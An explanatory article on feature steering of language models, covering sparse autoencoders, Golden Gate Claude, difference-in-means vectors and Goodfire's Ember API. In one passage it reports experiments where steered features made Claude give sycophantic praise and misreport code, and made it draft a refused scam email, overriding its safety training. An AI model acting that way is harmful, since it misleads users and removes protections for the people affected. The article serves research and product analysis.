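# Feature steering as a commercial way to control AI models

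## Features, steering and the older ways of controlling a model

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by turning one of its internal concepts up or down while the model runs. It leaves the user's question unchanged and doesn't require retraining. Anthropic demonstrated the technique publicly for 24 hours in May 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a version of its Claude chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The startup Goodfire sold steering to developers through an API (an interface through which one program calls another) until February 2026.

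Feature steering comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Anthropic does this research largely for safety, and said that the methods in its demonstration could also adjust features related to deception or dangerous code. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (November 2024) offered developers commercial uses, such as a consistent brand voice or a slider for how technical an answer should be. A technique developed for safety may therefore also make models better products, and people disagree about whether that is a drawback of the research. A capabilities externality is an advance in general AI capabilities, or in the pace of building them, that results from safety work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) used the term for side effects on what models can do, and gave as one example training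 models on user preferences, since users tend to prefer smarter models. Whether steering is a capabilities externality depends on what it does to a model and whether older methods already did as much.

### Inside the model

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character, and Claude's tokens are about 3.5 English characters long, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of a few paragraphs takes several hundred runs.

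A model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The model computes its activations from its weights and the text it is processing, so they differ from text to text. Fine-tuning changes the weights, steering changes the activations, and prompting changes the text from which the model computes its activations.

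Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a way that much of the steering literature relies on. The model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The running total for each token is called the residual stream. Layers can also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for a word like "it" can come to reflect the noun that "it" stands for. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

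Elhage and colleagues compare the residual stream to a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. This makes steering simple to implement, because a vector that an engineer adds at a middle layer reaches the later layers by the same route as anything the earlier layers added.

### Concepts as directions

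The residual stream's vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Early on, researchers looked for one concept per entry, or per artificial neuron, but did not find that arrangement. They now look for concepts in combinations of neurons, which Astral Codex Ten, a blog that surveyed the field in 2026, illustrates with a toy model of three neurons. Suppose a researcher runs the model on many texts about cats and the activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35. An arrow from zero to the point with those coordinates is a candidate for the "cat direction", and activations that lie far along it suggest that the text has to do with cats.

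*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the Anthropic paper behind Golden Gate Claude, starts from two hypotheses. The first is that neural networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in the space of their activations. A concept represented this way is called a feature. The second, superposition, is that a model can hold more features than this space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more such directions than it has dimensions. Neither hypothesis is settled. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) cites work suggesting that some features are not simple directions, but notes that the assumption that they are has worked well enough for steering.

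Finding a direction by averaging over texts about cats requires choosing that concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without being given a list of concepts. Researchers train this small, separate network on recorded activations from the model they want to study. Its first half converts each activation vector into a very long list of feature strengths. Its second half approximates the original vector by adding up the features' directions, each in proportion to its strength. Training penalises both inaccurate rebuilding and heavy use of features, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. People or other language models then label each feature based on the passages on which it is most active.

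Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model from March 2024. They recorded the residual stream halfway through the model's layers, where they expected to find abstract concepts. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any token. One feature in the largest SAE responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Other features responded to sarcasm, errors in code or deception.

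The decomposition is approximate, which matters to anyone who wants to sell the features as controls. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The labels are also only best guesses about what the features do. Astral Codex Ten describes how a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to the label.

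Once engineers have found a feature, they can steer the model by fixing the feature's strength at a chosen value, or adding to it, while the model runs. The later layers then compute with the altered vector. Activation steering is the wider family of methods that add a chosen vector to the activations, whether or not it comes from an SAE. All of these methods act at run time on a frozen model, as *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) puts it in its definition, so the weights do not change.

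### Prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting means controlling a model by written instructions in its input. A developer who builds a product on somebody else's model usually puts the standing instructions into a system prompt, a text that the software attaches to every input. She only has to write the text, which she can change in a minute, and the method works on any model she can reach through a chat window or an API. Prompting works as well as it does because the companies that sell the models have trained them to follow instructions, which models do poorly after only their first training on bulk text. But an instruction is just more text for the model to process, and the model may follow it badly or stop following it partway through a long answer. Goodfire, which was selling a rival method, told developers that hours of work on a prompt soon bring diminishing returns, with every change breaking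 something that had worked before. Many developers would recognise that description.

Fine-tuning is further training, on additional data, that changes a model's weights. According to *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for customers, the customer uploads a file of example prompts, each paired with the desired answer, and starts a training job that may take minutes or hours. The file must contain at least 10 examples, and OpenAI suggests starting with 50 good ones. The customer then tests the resulting model against the old one. OpenAI advises building those tests before spending anything on training. Goodfire itself recommended fine-tuning for adding new knowledge to a model, which steering cannot do because it only draws on what is already there.

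Full fine-tuning produces a complete new set of weights, which for GPT-3 means storing another 350 gigabytes for every task. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small add-on matrices, whose output the model adds to that of the original weights. In one set-up on GPT-3 the add-on took up 35 megabytes, about a ten-thousandth of the full model, so a hundred customised versions would need about 354 gigabytes in total instead of 35 terabytes. An operator can swap one add-on for another in a running service, or merge it into the weights so that the model runs no slower than the original. On the models tested, quality was as good as with full fine-tuning or better.

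Both forms require access to the weights. Users can download the weights of open-weight models and train them themselves, or the company that holds the weights can run the training for them. The second arrangement is becoming harder to get. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and active customers will no longer be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Anthropic does not currently offer fine-tuning through the Claude API, and asks interested customers to get in touch. Most customers of these two companies are therefore left with prompting.

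Once somebody has found a direction, steering with it requires no training data, but it requires changing the model's activations while the model is running. Users therefore have to run the model on their own machines or pay a provider that exposes the controls, as Goodfire did. An ordinary API that takes in text and returns text doesn't give access to the activations.

### "Answer more concisely"

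Suppose that a company runs a customer-service chatbot whose answers are too long.

The developer first adds the sentence "Answer concisely" to the system prompt. The model processes it along with the customer's question, and the layers that carry information between tokens let it influence each token of the answer. The model itself does not change. The developer can also ask for three sentences or fifty words, so Goodfire overstated the problem when it argued that this kind of prompting forces a binary choice, concise or not. However, she cannot make sure that the model keeps to the limit.

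If she fine-tunes instead, she writes short, correct answers to perhaps 50 typical questions and runs a training job, which shifts the weights to make brief answers more probable. The chatbot is then brief with every customer, without any instruction, until she trains it again or goes back to the old model. With LoRA, the changes are stored in a small separate file, which she can load for some customers and leave out for others.

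To steer, she needs a direction for conciseness. With an SAE, she would search the labels for a feature that seems to match and raise its strength. Goodfire published a chart of average response length under this kind of steering. Stolfo and colleagues, at ETH Zürich and Microsoft Research, found a direction without an SAE. They took a set of requests and made a copy of each with a phrase such as "The answer should be brief" added. They ran the model on both versions, recorded the residual stream at the last token, subtracted one vector from the other and averaged the differences over all the pairs. This largely cancels out the content of the requests and leaves a direction associated with brevity. They then multiplied that direction by a number they chose, called the steering factor, and added it to the residual stream at one layer, at every token.

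They tried this on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. They requested a film plot involving a dream, a fist fight and superpowers, with no instruction about length.

| Steering factor | Sentences in the answer | Words in the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

The single sentence at the bottom still includes a girl, a dream, a fight and a power. This example covers only one request, and the number of sentences rises slightly between factors of 5 and 10, but answers to 50 other requests also got shorter as the factor increased. These factor values are of little use outside this experiment, because another model or layer would need different ones.

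Stolfo and colleagues derived the vector from prompts. In effect, they measured how "be brief" changes the activations, then added that change without the words, at whatever strength they chose. Steering can also be combined with prompting. When the request set a limit of between one and five sentences, the model kept to it significantly more often with steering added than with the written instruction alone.

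Developers have more reason to care about length now than they did in 2024, because reasoning models write out long intermediate working before they answer, often more than a question needs. A growing body of work, including *VERS* (2026), uses steering to shorten it. But conciseness is an easy test for steering, because anyone can count words and a model steered too far still gives some sort of answer. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which the effect of a steering vector varied widely between behaviours and was sometimes the opposite of what the researchers wanted.

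## How Golden Gate Claude worked

Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude by fixing one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet far above its normal strength. The feature came from the largest of the three sparse autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on that model. Their paper gives the autoencoder's formulas and describes the steering exactly, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, though Anthropic keeps the model's size secret.

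### From activations to features

Let x be the residual stream's vector at one token, halfway through the model's layers. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Training sets eᵢ, a list of weights as long as x, and bᵢ, a single number. The dot product eᵢ · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when x points in much the same direction as eᵢ. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a negative bᵢ keeps the feature off unless the dot product exceeds −bᵢ.

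The second half, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation of x from these strengths:

x̂ = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, and b₀ is a fixed offset. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a large collection of recorded activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term penalizes inaccuracy, measured as the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector. The second penalizes heavy use of features and grows with the total strength of the active ones. The constant λ, which Templeton and colleagues set to 5, determines how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up to have fewer active features.

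The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖ because, without it, training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would reduce the penalty without changing the rebuilt vector. The researchers therefore treat aᵢ = fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ as the feature's strength. Its direction is uᵢ, which is dᵢ scaled to a length of 1. The penalty is also known to make the autoencoder underestimate the strengths of active features, and Templeton and colleagues believe that this harms the results significantly.

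The three autoencoders differed in their share of "dead" features, which were never active in the test sample. The table gives the share for each.

| Features in the autoencoder | Dead features | Features left (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A larger autoencoder picks up rarer concepts and divides common ones more finely. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. Even the largest missed some concepts the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Anthropic wrote in a post accompanying the paper that finding all the features with the same technique would take far more computing than training the model had. Anyone who wants to steer towards a particular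 concept may therefore find no feature specific to it, or several with no obvious choice among them.

### Clamping and adding

Once the researchers had chosen a feature, they had to get its altered strength back into the running model. They could have replaced x with the rebuilt vector x̂, but that would have thrown away everything the autoencoder had failed to capture, which could be as much as 35% of the variance. Instead they split the activation into two parts:

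x = x̂ + r

The remainder r is the reconstruction error. The researchers fixed the chosen feature at a new strength c, which they call clamping, and left every other feature at the strength the encoder had computed. They then recalculated the rebuilt vector, added the same r back and ran the remaining layers on the result. They did this at every token of every input.

Most of the terms cancel. The new activation x′ differs from the old one only along the direction of the clamped feature:

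x′ = x + (c − aᵢ) uᵢ

So the autoencoder's inaccuracy doesn't directly damage the model's output. It can still weaken the steering, because clamping doesn't change any part of the model's representation of the bridge that is in r.

A simpler method adds a constant amount k of the direction, whatever the feature's current strength:

x′ = x + k uᵢ

Stolfo and colleagues applied their brevity vector this way. This method needs only the direction, while clamping also needs the encoder to measure how strong the feature already is at each token.

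A made-up example with three dimensions shows the difference. The activation at some token is (2, 1, 0), the feature's direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the feature is off. The feature's highest observed strength is 0.4, and an engineer clamps it to ten times that, or 4. This adds 4 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0, 2.4, 3.2) to the activation, giving (2, 3.4, 3.2). A second token is identical except that the feature is already on at 0.3, so its activation before clamping is (2, 1.18, 0.24).

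| | Feature off | Feature already at 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before steering | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1.18, 0.24) |
| Clamped to 4 | (2, 3.4, 3.2) | (2, 3.4, 3.2) |
| With 4 added | (2, 3.4, 3.2) | (2, 3.58, 3.44) |

Clamping brings both tokens to the same strength of 4. Adding keeps the difference between them, so the second token ends up at 4.3.

At settings this high, clamping and adding have nearly the same effect. A feature's natural strength lies between zero and its maximum, so clamping it to ten times the maximum adds between nine and ten times the maximum, which is within about a tenth of what the adding method adds. The gap is wider at lower settings. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the best strength for an Eiffel Tower feature is only about twice its maximum, and at that strength clamping makes the model mention the tower in more answers than adding does, with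 no loss of fluency. On Google's Gemma models, adding has worked better, and nobody has a settled explanation for the difference.

The choice between clamping a feature and adding or subtracting a constant matters most when turning the feature down. Clamping to zero removes the feature's activation and doesn't change tokens where the feature is off. Subtracting a constant would push those tokens in the opposite direction. Engineers who want that opposite push can also clamp the feature to a negative value, which the encoder never produces.

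Templeton and colleagues state their settings as multiples of the feature's maximum activation in the autoencoder's training data, so "ten times" means ten times that maximum. Multiplying the feature's current activation by ten would have no effect at most tokens, because its activation there is zero.

The researchers usually had to push a feature beyond its natural range to get an interesting result. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, while related features tend to be active together in ordinary text. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum activation, and the value that worked varied from feature to feature. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically broke down and might repeat a single token indefinitely. Smaller models seem to tolerate much less. Setting the Eiffel Tower feature in Llama above roughly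 four times its maximum nearly always produces gibberish.

### The bridge, the bug and other experiments

The evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge feature's label was unusually strong. When the feature was most active, the model was almost always processing a reference to the bridge. At lower strengths, the feature also responded to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. The researchers ran the model on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. In each language, this feature had a higher average strength than any other feature.

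Anthropic's researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answers that it is an AI model and has none. With the feature clamped, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

The researchers more carefully tested a feature for errors in code, from the smallest autoencoder. It was active when the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence about walking directions. It also responded to division by zero and other invalid operations. These results suggested that the feature represented coding errors in general, but they did not yet show whether it affected what the model wrote.

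The researchers tested for an effect with a short Python session that defines a function for adding two numbers and calls it on 1 and 2. The model had to continue the text by predicting what Python would print.

- With correct code and no steering, the model continued with 3. When the researchers clamped the feature to three times its maximum, it produced an error message instead, which complained that the plus sign cannot combine an integer with an integer.
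- With the misspelled variable and no steering, the model correctly predicted an error. At minus five times the maximum it continued with 3, as if the bug were not there.
- The researchers then added the symbol with which Python invites a new line of code to the end of the buggy session, again at minus five. The model wrote the function out afresh with the spelling corrected.

Templeton and colleagues call the last result delicate because it depended on details of the prompt. It is also the result most relevant to whether steering makes a model more capable, though Claude 3 Sonnet could presumably have corrected the spelling if asked.

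They ran many more tests of this kind. Some of the features below affected what the model claimed about itself or overrode its safety training.

| Feature | Setting (multiple of maximum) | Change in the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Advice on reaching a grocery store down the street changed from walking to walking across the bridge |
| Addition | 5 | The model gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and explained that the function adds |
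| Sycophantic praise | 5 | A user who claimed to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" received lavish praise instead of a correction |
| Scam emails | 10 | The model drafted a plea for $1,000,000 that it would normally refuse to write |
| Internal conflict | 2 | The model revealed a word that the user had told it to forget, instead of claiming to have forgotten it |
| AI assistant | −2 | The model described itself as a person |

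These results support the researchers' feature labels, because they had labelled each feature from texts in which it was active but steered mostly in texts where it was not. If a label had been wrong, steering would have been unlikely to produce the behavior it described. But the researchers picked the features and adjusted the steering strengths by hand, and they reported examples instead of success rates. They also cautioned that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety in practice.

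The scam email also matters for commercial use, because Claude 3 Sonnet's harmlessness training did not hold once someone could set its features directly. Anthropic pointed out that its users could not do this, and that people with a model's weights have much simpler ways to remove its safeguards. A company that sells steering, however, gives its customers some direct control over features.

### Twenty-four hours in public

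Within days of publishing the paper, Anthropic put the steered model on claude.ai, its chat site, where visitors could reach it by clicking a small picture of the bridge. Anthropic did not state in its announcement how strongly it had clamped the feature. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

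In *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison reported that when he asked the model for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". The model also gave him a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, with instructions to wipe away any fog and pour the chocolate over a combination of bridge and brick, which would then remain open to pedestrians. The recipe was unusable, but Willison found the responses "absurdly fun and weird", as did many other people.

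Anthropic presented the demonstration as a sign that it was beginning to understand how language models work. It described the method as a "precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations, and said it involved no request to play a part, no hidden system prompt and no fine-tuning. In the post that accompanied the paper, Anthropic also concluded that the features do more than accompany concepts in the text, since changing them changes the model's behaviour, and that they are likely to be a faithful part of how the model represents the world.

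The intervention can fairly be called "surgical" because it moves the activations along one direction out of millions, but it affected answers on subjects as unrelated as pelicans, pretzels and pocket money. A company that wants a friendlier support chatbot needs to change one aspect of the answers and leave the rest alone. Golden Gate Claude couldn't show whether steering can do that, because its appeal came from the bridge appearing where it didn't belong.

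The demonstration also did not compare steering with other methods. A system prompt telling Claude to mention the bridge in every answer would have produced many similar conversations. Anthropic pointed out that it had not used one, which matters for understanding the model but does not show customers which method works better.

Anthropic had about 12 million live features to choose from and picked one for a famous landmark, which is easy to recognise in an answer. The feature's label was also already well supported. Templeton and colleagues say they selected the features in that part of the paper for their straightforward interpretations, and that these are not a representative sample. One success of this kind does not indicate how often steering would work for a feature labelled "formal tone" or "concise". Anthropic studied steering more systematically later in 2024, using 29 features.

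Anthropic's conclusion about faithful representation needs more support than the bridge example. Setting a direction to ten times its natural maximum shows that the later layers respond to it at that strength, but they might respond differently, or hardly at all, at the strengths that occur in normal use. The paper does contain some evidence from the normal range. The researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then set the active features to zero one by one to see which mattered most for the answer "Sacramento". The top five were features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, as one would hope. But the researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and other prompts gave less tidy results.

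Outside researchers have been more reserved. Bhalla (2024) cited Golden Gate Claude as one compelling demonstration that intervention may be possible in certain cases, but called the link between interpreting a model and intervening in it "tenuous in practice". Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated Anthropic's main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available autoencoders. They extracted features and steered with them, but found that the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and that features on similar themes were hard to tell apart.

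Ronge and colleagues point to another problem with how researchers check feature labels. Language models write most of the labels without seeing what a feature does to the output, so researchers rely on steering to confirm them. Steering is also the practical use that correct labels are supposed to allow. If it works only for well-chosen features at carefully adjusted strengths, it is a poor check on the millions of labels that nobody has examined. The replication by Ronge and colleagues used a much smaller model than Claude 3 Sonnet, and larger models may well be easier to steer. Outsiders can't test this on Claude because Anthropic does not release its weights.

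### Other ways to find a direction

The steering step works with any vector that has the right number of dimensions, and some ways of getting one take less compute than training an autoencoder with 34 million features.

The most common method is the difference in means, which Stolfo and colleagues used to find their brevity vector. An engineer averages the model's activations over a set of texts that show the behaviour she wants, then subtracts the average over a set that don't. The texts don't have to come in matched pairs, as they did in that study. The method requires no training, only the two sets of texts and access to the activations. Its weakness is that any other difference between the sets also ends up in the vector. If the brief examples are more casual than the long ones, the model will become more casual as well as briefer.

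The engineer can also train the vector directly. She freezes the model's weights, adds a vector of adjustable numbers to the activations at one layer, and gives the model example questions with the answers she wants. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the vector to make those answers more probable. This is close to fine-tuning, but she trains only as many numbers as the residual stream has entries. She still needs example answers, and enough access to the model to calculate how each number affects the output. The trained vector fits her examples, but it has no label, and she may not know what else it changes.

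Both methods produce one vector at a time, for a behaviour chosen in advance. An autoencoder takes far more computation up front but then supplies millions of directions. Templeton and colleagues typically needed only one or a few well-chosen prompts to find a suitable one.

They also compared feature steering with a simpler method in seven cases where steering with a feature had worked. For each case, they computed a difference-in-means vector from the one or two examples that had led them to the feature. This vector steered about as well as the feature in two cases, gender bias and agreement. In the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, they could not get it to work at any strength they tried.

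This comparison favours the autoencoder, because the researchers included only cases where its features had already succeeded, and because one or two examples are very few for a method that relies on averaging. They acknowledge that the simpler methods may do as well or better with more examples, and they expect features to be useful mainly for revealing directions that nobody had thought to specify. That is more useful to a company with many customers who want different things than to a developer who wants to change one behaviour and can write the examples herself.

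## How steering was sold to developers

Anthropic and Goodfire both offered developers direct control over a model's features in 2024, but neither seems to offer it now. Anthropic ran a small experiment for selected testers. Goodfire built a commercial product, Ember, and published enough about it to show what developers could do with features and what providing them required.

### Anthropic's Beta Steering API

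In the last week of June 2024, about a month after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's head of developer relations, Alex Albert, described a steering API in a conference talk, *What's new from Anthropic and what's next* (Albert, 2024). He said a few beta testers were using it to find features for particular attributes and clamp them, and he hoped to give more developers access later. The research behind the API was on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had replaced with Claude 3.5 Sonnet days before the talk.

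On its sign-up form, Anthropic offered testers access to some of Claude's features, along with documentation and example code. If there was enough demand, it would add a Slack channel where testers could talk to its staff. In return, it asked them to share what they built and give feedback on the design. Applicants had to explain who they were and what they planned to do, because places were limited. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future* described the offer similarly.

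Developers could not have built a business on Anthropic's steering API. Testers had to agree not to use it in production systems or customer-facing apps, and Anthropic could change it, end it or revoke a tester's access at any time. Testers also had to promise not to use steering to get around Claude's ethical training. Anthropic had reason to ask for this, since its researchers had made the model write a scam email by clamping one feature.

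The wider release that Albert hoped for does not appear to have happened. Anthropic's first developer newsletter, sent that summer, covered longer outputs and a prompt generator but did not mention steering. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list dozens of changes between September 22 and November 9, 2026, none of which gives developers control over features. OpenAI and Google do not seem to have announced anything comparable to the 2024 beta either.

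Anthropic has removed some of the older numerical controls. Developers could once set a "temperature", which determines how random the choice of each token is. On Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic launched in October 2026, a request that sets the temperature can return an error. Developers can still adjust an "effort" setting, which controls how much reasoning the model generates before it answers.

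### What Ember offered

Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024, according to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors. Goodfire called it the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer a neural network's internal workings. "Hosted" meant Goodfire ran the models on its own machines, so developers needed only an API key. Ember supported two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose names give their size in billions of weights.

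Developers could find features in three ways. They could type in a phrase, and Ember would search the feature labels for similar meanings. They could supply two sets of example conversations, and Ember would look for features that distinguished the two sets. This resembles the difference-in-means method, except that the developer gets a list of labelled features instead of a single unlabelled vector. Developers could also describe the behaviour they wanted and let a function called Auto Steer choose the features and their strengths.

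Goodfire said it had built Auto Steer because finding the right features at the right strength is hard in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B. This difficulty weakens the case for giving developers a catalogue of features. With Auto Steer, a developer writes a request in English, as she would in an ordinary prompt, and an automatic system interprets it. Unlike with a prompt, she can inspect and change the features the system picks.

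Goodfire's *Quickstart*, the introductory guide for developers, includes an example that makes the model tell jokes whenever it talks like a pirate. It needs only a few calls:

1. `variant = goodfire.Variant("meta-llama/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct")` creates a "variant", which is the base model together with a list of edits. The list starts out empty.
2. `goodfire.conditional.AutoConditional("pirates", ...)` turns a description into a condition. Ember picks the relevant features, five in this case, and decides how active they have to be.
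3. `variant.set_when(conditional, {joke_features[0]: 0.5, joke_features[1]: 0.5})` sets two joke features to 0.5, on Ember's own scale, whenever the condition holds. The developer has found these two features beforehand.
4. `client.chat.completions.create(messages=..., model=variant)` sends the conversation and returns the steered answer.

The guide then shows how to stop this. Calling `variant.abort_when(pirate_features > 0.75)` makes Ember break off the answer if the pirate features become too strong. The developer's program then receives an error that it has to handle.

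Conditions are probably Ember's most interesting function, because they combine reading features with changing them. Goodfire suggested a customer-service agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects that a customer is angry, though customers might soon learn to act angry to get the discount. Goodfire also used a condition against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. When Ember detected a jailbreak pattern, it turned up the refusal feature. Goodfire tested this with prompts from StrongREJECT, a public collection of harmful requests, and claimed a drastic improvement with no effect on performance, speed or cost. How well a condition limits side effects in harmless conversations depends on the detector's accuracy.

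Developers could also use Ember without steering a model. The `inspect` function listed the most active features in a conversation, or at a single token such as the punchline of a joke. Developers could export how strongly each feature was active and train a classifier on those values. In one trial, Goodfire used three features, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", to classify the sentiment of financial texts with 75% accuracy. That accuracy is hard to assess without knowing how often a guess would have been right, but the classifier was easy to understand.

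Goodfire designed Ember so that developers could try it without rewriting their software. Programs written for OpenAI's API worked with Ember if they sent their requests to Goodfire's address and attached the list of edits to each one. Because the edits arrived with the request, a company could give each customer a differently steered model without storing a separate copy of the model for each. Developers could also save a variant as a small text file and load it later.

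### Goodfire's case for steering

Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, made the commercial case for steering in November 2024, when developers could already try a research preview. Goodfire presented steering as a supplement to prompts, with developers still writing a careful system prompt and adjusting features where it fell short. Ho saw writing a prompt as an indirect attempt to activate a certain set of features, so he thought developers may as well set those features directly.

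A developer who steers a model sets a few features to strengths she chooses, whereas a prompt activates many related features together, at strengths that occur naturally and vary from token to token.

Ho's main practical argument was that steering is continuous. He imagined a company with ten customer segments, each wanting a different level of brevity and technical detail. The company would keep one prompt and adjust the features for each segment, instead of maintaining ten prompts. It could also give users sliders to set their own preferences. Ho extended the idea to image and music generators, where a user might ask for 20% more balloons or 30% more of a classical style. He claimed that prompting alone could do none of this.

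The strength of a feature doesn't translate directly into how much of something appears in the output. In the film-plot example from Stolfo and colleagues, equal increases in the steering factor shortened the answer by very different amounts. To build a slider that reliably delivered 20% more balloons, a developer would have to measure the effect at many settings and correct for it. Ten sets of feature strengths also need testing, much as ten prompts do. A developer can get part of the same convenience from a single prompt with a blank for the customer's preferred level of detail.

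Ho described steering as "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning". He argued that fine-tuning takes expertise, time and money, and that the model often picks up accidental patterns from the training examples that are very hard to track down. Changing a feature is as quick as trying a new prompt. He made an exception for new knowledge, which steering cannot add. The "zero data" claim is fair for customers, but Goodfire first had to train an autoencoder on a large collection of activations.

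Ho also reported that Goodfire's potential customers were avoiding fine-tuning because they preferred to revise their prompts quickly and move to newer models. He saw this as an opportunity for steering, which is as quick as prompting. But the wish to switch models is also a reason to avoid steering, because a list of feature edits works only with the model and autoencoder it was made for, while a prompt usually works on the next model with few changes.

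The article offered little evidence beyond a chart of answer lengths and a screenshot of "Conscious Llama", a steered model that, unlike the base model, discussed consciousness in depth. Goodfire said that engineers could make customisations in minutes that would have taken months of fine-tuning, but it didn't report a trial comparing the two methods on the same job.

### Safeguards

One selling point in Ho's article was that developers could make a model engage in ways it previously would not. That appeals both to someone writing a villain for a game and to someone who wants help with a crime. On December 23, 2024, Goodfire published an account of its safety measures. It had removed from Ember the features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and it filtered both user inputs and model outputs. Safety researchers who wanted to study the removed features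 could apply for access by email.

Removing features is only as reliable as the labels that identify them. A harmless-sounding feature may have harmful uses, and turning down a feature unrelated to dangerous content could also weaken the model's refusals. The output filter is therefore the more important protection, since it doesn't depend on knowing which feature someone changed.

These measures applied only to Goodfire's own service. On January 10, 2025, according to its blog, Goodfire publicly released its autoencoders for both Llama models, so anyone with enough hardware could steer the same models without Goodfire's filters. This probably added little risk, since the models' weights were already public. But a steering company can control misuse much more effectively if it keeps both the model and the autoencoder private, as Anthropic did.

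### What it takes to run a steering service

Goodfire could offer steering for Llama because Meta publishes the weights. It could not have done the same for Claude or OpenAI's main models unless Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to build it in.

The provider also needs a new autoencoder and new feature labels for every model, because each model arranges its activations differently. According to Contrary Research, the bottlenecks in recording activations for the autoencoder are computing power and efficient software. Even so, after Meta released Llama 3.3 on December 6, 2024, Goodfire added support for it to Ember before the end of the month.

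Activations are harder to record from larger models. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, an article from February 2026, Goodfire explained how it recorded them from an open model with a trillion parameters. It had to build a modified version of the software that runs the model, because ordinary serving software is designed to produce text quickly, not to output the values the model computes along the way.

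Steering takes very little computation. The residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 entries, so adding a direction at one layer takes 8,192 additions per token, while the model performs roughly 70 billion multiplications for the same token. Clamping and conditions take more computation because they also need the encoder. With an autoencoder of 65,000 features, the encoder adds about 530 million multiplications per token, which is still less than 1% of the model's total.

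Customers who steer the same model differently can share hardware. A server normally processes many requests in one batch, because loading the model's weights from memory takes much of the time and one load can serve the whole batch. Each token in the batch has its own activation vector, so the software can add a different steering direction for each customer. One direction for Llama 3.3 70B takes about 16 kilobytes at two bytes per entry, far less than a typical LoRA add-on.

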